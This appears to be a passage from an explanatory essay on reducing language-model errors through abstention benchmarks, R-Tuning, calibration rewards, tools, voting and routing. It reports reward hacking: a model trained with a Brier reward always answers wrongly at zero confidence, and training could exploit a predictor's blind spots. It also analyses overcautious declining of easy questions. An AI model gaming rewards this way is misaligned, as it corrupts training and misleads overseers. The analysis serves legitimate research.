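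*AA-Omniscience* does penalize errors. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would get 0. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, has published these top scores:

| Date | Best model | Score |
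|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| October 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that models had mastered, which lowered most models' scores, so the last step in the table probably understates the improvement.

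A higher score can come from knowing more or from guessing less. The published figures are enough to separate the two. The rows for version 1.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the GPT-5.5 row from the Artificial Analysis results of April 2026, and the Gemini 3 Pro row from a news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. (The article describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, but Gemini 3 Pro's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate can't be shares of the same total. The table uses the company's own definition, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct.)

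| Model | Version | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Declined or partly right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% (calculated) | 5% | 37% |

Between the two Gemini models, the share of wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points, and a rise in non-answers accounted for most of the drop. The Nature study found the opposite shift, from non-answers to wrong answers. The change in test questions is unlikely to explain the drop, because removing questions that models had mastered should have made wrong answers more common.

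The penalty for wrong answers also determines which of the two newest models is better. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also about 17 more wrong, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

A low hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model can reach one by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It may also be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

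Errors now count against models in at least one headline ranking too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall index and the hallucination rate another 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, a guess therefore raises the index score only if it is more than 58% likely to be right. This penalty is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one of the nine tests in the index.

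Developers may still worry that users prefer a model that always answers, but the evidence on this is limited. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 admitted ignorance less often than its peers but ranked only seventh for text on Arena.ai, where people compare responses without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus models held most of the top places. People there judge much more than factual answers, so the rankings show only that a model can be popular without being the most likely to answer.

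None of these results is about easy questions. AA-Omniscience, for example, includes a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced "the myth of the endogenously given". A model that has learned to decline that question may still miscount the letters in a word.

### Training a model to decline

Penalties for wrong answers on a test reward abstention but don't teach a model when to abstain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) observe that ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to output the right answer whether or not it knows that answer, and they suspect this teaches the model to guess.

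Researchers first have the model answer every question in the training data. If its answer matches the official one, they add "I am sure" after the official answer, and if not, they add "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on these examples. When later asked a question, the model answers and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure, so a program can withhold the unsure answers.

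The team tested R-Tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On the questions they answered, the R-Tuned models were much more accurate than ordinary tuned models were on all the questions. That comparison favors R-Tuning, because any model looks better if it can skip difficult questions. A fairer measure is average precision, which covers every question and is high when a model's right answers are also its most confident ones. On this measure, R-Tuning did better than ordinary tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but by more than three points in only three, all with the largest model. In two of those three, ordinary tuning scored lower on the largest model than on the middle one, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

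In a second version of the method, the researchers judged what the model knew by how consistent its answers were, without using official answers. They asked it each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked even better than the first version. But it would teach a model to be sure of a wrong answer that it gives every time, such as a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

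Researchers have since extended the idea to models that look things up. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training a model to refuse when neither it nor its retrieved documents can supply the answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining that discourages a model from storing facts, so that it relies on the text it receives. With a confidence threshold for declining, such models' accuracy on the questions they attempted was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary models, and they attempted at least as many. The likely drawback is that they need a document for facts that an ordinary model could recall.

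Every method that makes a model decline questions also withholds some right answers. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compares 14 such methods and finds that most lean towards answering, so many errors remain. One method catches far more errors by declining much more often.

This cost is much higher on easy questions, because most of the model's answers to them are right. Suppose a method withholds 80% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones:

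| Invented figures, 1,000 questions of each kind | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before | 20 | 500 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 16 | 400 |
| Right answers withheld | 49 | 25 |
| Wrong answers that remain | 4 | 100 |

The method withholds 16 wrong answers for every right one on the hard questions, but on the easy questions it withholds three right answers for every wrong one. Users would see the model repeatedly decline tasks it can obviously do, and a developer might reasonably prefer to accept the remaining errors.

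Another approach is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. A common choice is the Brier reward. If the outcome $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence $q$, the reward is

$$-(c - q)^2$$

A model can exploit this reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns the maximum reward of zero every time. That is probably what happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where training with this reward lowered accuracy from 9.3% to zero. Training with a simple logarithmic reward did the same. Both models were very well calibrated because their answers were always wrong and their stated confidence was zero.

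Adding a point for each right answer closes the loophole. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is still $p$, and the average reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is higher the more often the model is right. In the same study, a modified version of the logarithmic reward raised accuracy to 20.2% and cut the calibration error from 50.6 points to 15.8. Calibration rewards can therefore work without making a model less accurate, but the details of the reward matter enormously.

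### Restoring what fine-tuning removed

Abstention can't restore right answers that the model used to give. To keep those answers, developers need to limit what fine-tuning changes. The best-documented method is mixing pretraining text into RLHF, which recovered much of InstructGPT's lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors liked the resulting responses as much as before. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model worked less well, because it lowered the reward and didn't fully restore performance on some of the tests.

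The main drawback of the mixed training is extra computation, because the model has to process pretraining text as well as prompts. It also requires suitable text, which someone who fine-tunes another company's model may not have.

Averaging is cheaper. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but not their number or arrangement, so a developer who has saved the earlier version can combine the two:

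$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the tuned model, and lowering it moves the model back towards the earlier one. Some value in between may keep most of the tuned model's helpfulness and recover part of what it lost, but the best value for one task may not suit another. The developer has to try several values and measure accuracy and people's preferences at each one.

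For easy questions, the only direct evidence is that mixing in pretraining text removed the loss on HellaSwag. Neither method can help with a weakness the base model already had, such as the LLaMA base models' failures on elementary science.

### Calculators and code

Tools remove the cause of many errors on easy questions. A calculator's result doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits a number, and a letter-counting program gives the same count whether or not the phrase is familiar. Among tasks that people find easy, the strongest evidence that tools help comes from images. Image-processing programs raised Claude Fable 5's score on ActiveVision from 3.5% to 50.6%.

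Small changes to how a question is written, such as adding commas to long numbers or separators between letters, can prevent some of these errors without a tool. These changes take little effort, but someone has to know in advance that the question needs them.

A tool helps only if the model uses it, and a model may be less likely to use one when a question looks trivial. Suppose a model gets 5% of short sums and 90% of long ones wrong when it works without a calculator. If it uses a calculator that is always correct on 20% of the short sums and 99% of the long ones, its error rate falls to 4% on short sums and 0.9% on long ones.

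| Invented figures | Short sums | Long sums |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a calculator | 5% | 90% |
| Sums on which the model uses the calculator | 20% | 99% |
| Errors with the calculator available | 4% | 0.9% |

The model has improved on both kinds of sum, but it now makes more mistakes on the short ones than on the long ones. A developer could avoid this by sending every sum to the calculator, but that would add some delay to questions the model nearly always gets right.

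### Why a vote fixes some errors and not others

If a model's answers to the same question vary, it can answer several times and submit the most common answer. This works because random mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each get 90% of their answers to a set of easy questions right. The first has a 90% chance of being right on every question, independently each time. A majority of five answers is then right with probability

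$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + 10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 = 0.991$$

so its error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%. The second model always gets nine questions in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its five answers to the tenth question agree with each other, and its error rate stays at 10%.

Majority voting can lower accuracy. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right only about 32% of the time.

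In Kim and colleagues' measurements on school maths templates, voting removed some errors but not others. On the recipe problem, 16 votes removed most of the errors that Qwen2.5-Math still made with four, so those errors were mostly random. But gpt-oss-20b still had trouble with the fraction 2/7 even with 24 votes.

This limits how much voting can help newer models. Hägele and colleagues found that as Qwen3 models got larger, a growing share of their remaining error on easy questions was consistent, and voting doesn't correct consistent errors. Asking a question in different wordings may help more than repeating the same one, since a new wording can change the tokens or remove a misleading phrase. Either method takes five or sixteen times as much compute for every question, even though the first answer to an easy question is usually right.

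### A second check for doubtful questions

Developers can avoid most of that expense by training a separate model to predict whether the main model will get a question right. The system then needs extra work only for the questions the predictor flags, which it can reject or route to a calculator, a stronger model or a person.

Routing suits easy questions much better than rejection does. In the invented example of a method that withholds answers, the method flags 65 of the 1,000 easy questions. If the system rejects them, users lose 49 right answers. If it sends them to a second system that costs ten times as much per question and gets them right, users lose none, and the total cost rises by 65%. Voting over sixteen answers to every question would raise it by 1,500%.

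Predicting the failures is the difficult part. How hard people find a question is a reasonable guide on average, as Zhou and colleagues found, but it can't identify the few easy questions that a model fails. For gpt-oss-20b, a predictor would have to learn that 2/7 signals a likely error and 3/7 doesn't. It could learn this from a record of the model's own errors, but somebody first has to find enough of those errors, and a new model may fail on different questions.

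### Putting human difficulty into training

In the Nature study, Zhou and colleagues suggest two aims that developers could add to the training loss, though they tested neither. One is to increase difficulty concordance, so that a model's failures follow human expectations. The other is to reduce the number of wrong answers that people accept when they check. They also call for larger collections of human difficulty ratings and human checks, which developers could use to train AI supervisors to find the right level of avoidance.

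Concordance is a poor aim by itself, because a model can increase it by doing worse on hard questions. If a model gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, failing all the hard ones would make its errors match human difficulty more closely. A sensible training objective would still reward right answers but penalize mistakes on easy questions more heavily. For the same amount of training, this would probably slow progress on hard questions and on the benchmarks that developers compete on.

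Training would also need better difficulty ratings than the study's. Its scale for addition counts only carries, and 13 + 9 and 24427 + 7120 each have one, so training on that scale would treat mistakes on the two sums as equally surprising.

The second aim is more promising. It means penalizing convincing errors more than obvious ones, so that a model no longer gains by defending a wrong answer well. Wen and colleagues' experiment with rewards for true correctness gives it some indirect support. But developers would need to know the right answer and predict whether people would accept a wrong one. If another model made that prediction, training could exploit its mistakes and produce errors that people miss but that the predicting model classed as easy to catch.

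Developers have taken the option to decline further than any of the Nature paper's other suggestions. But R-Tuning uses the model's own mistakes to choose which questions it should decline, and calibration rewards also depend on whether the model's answers are right. Neither method gives extra weight to questions that people would find easy.
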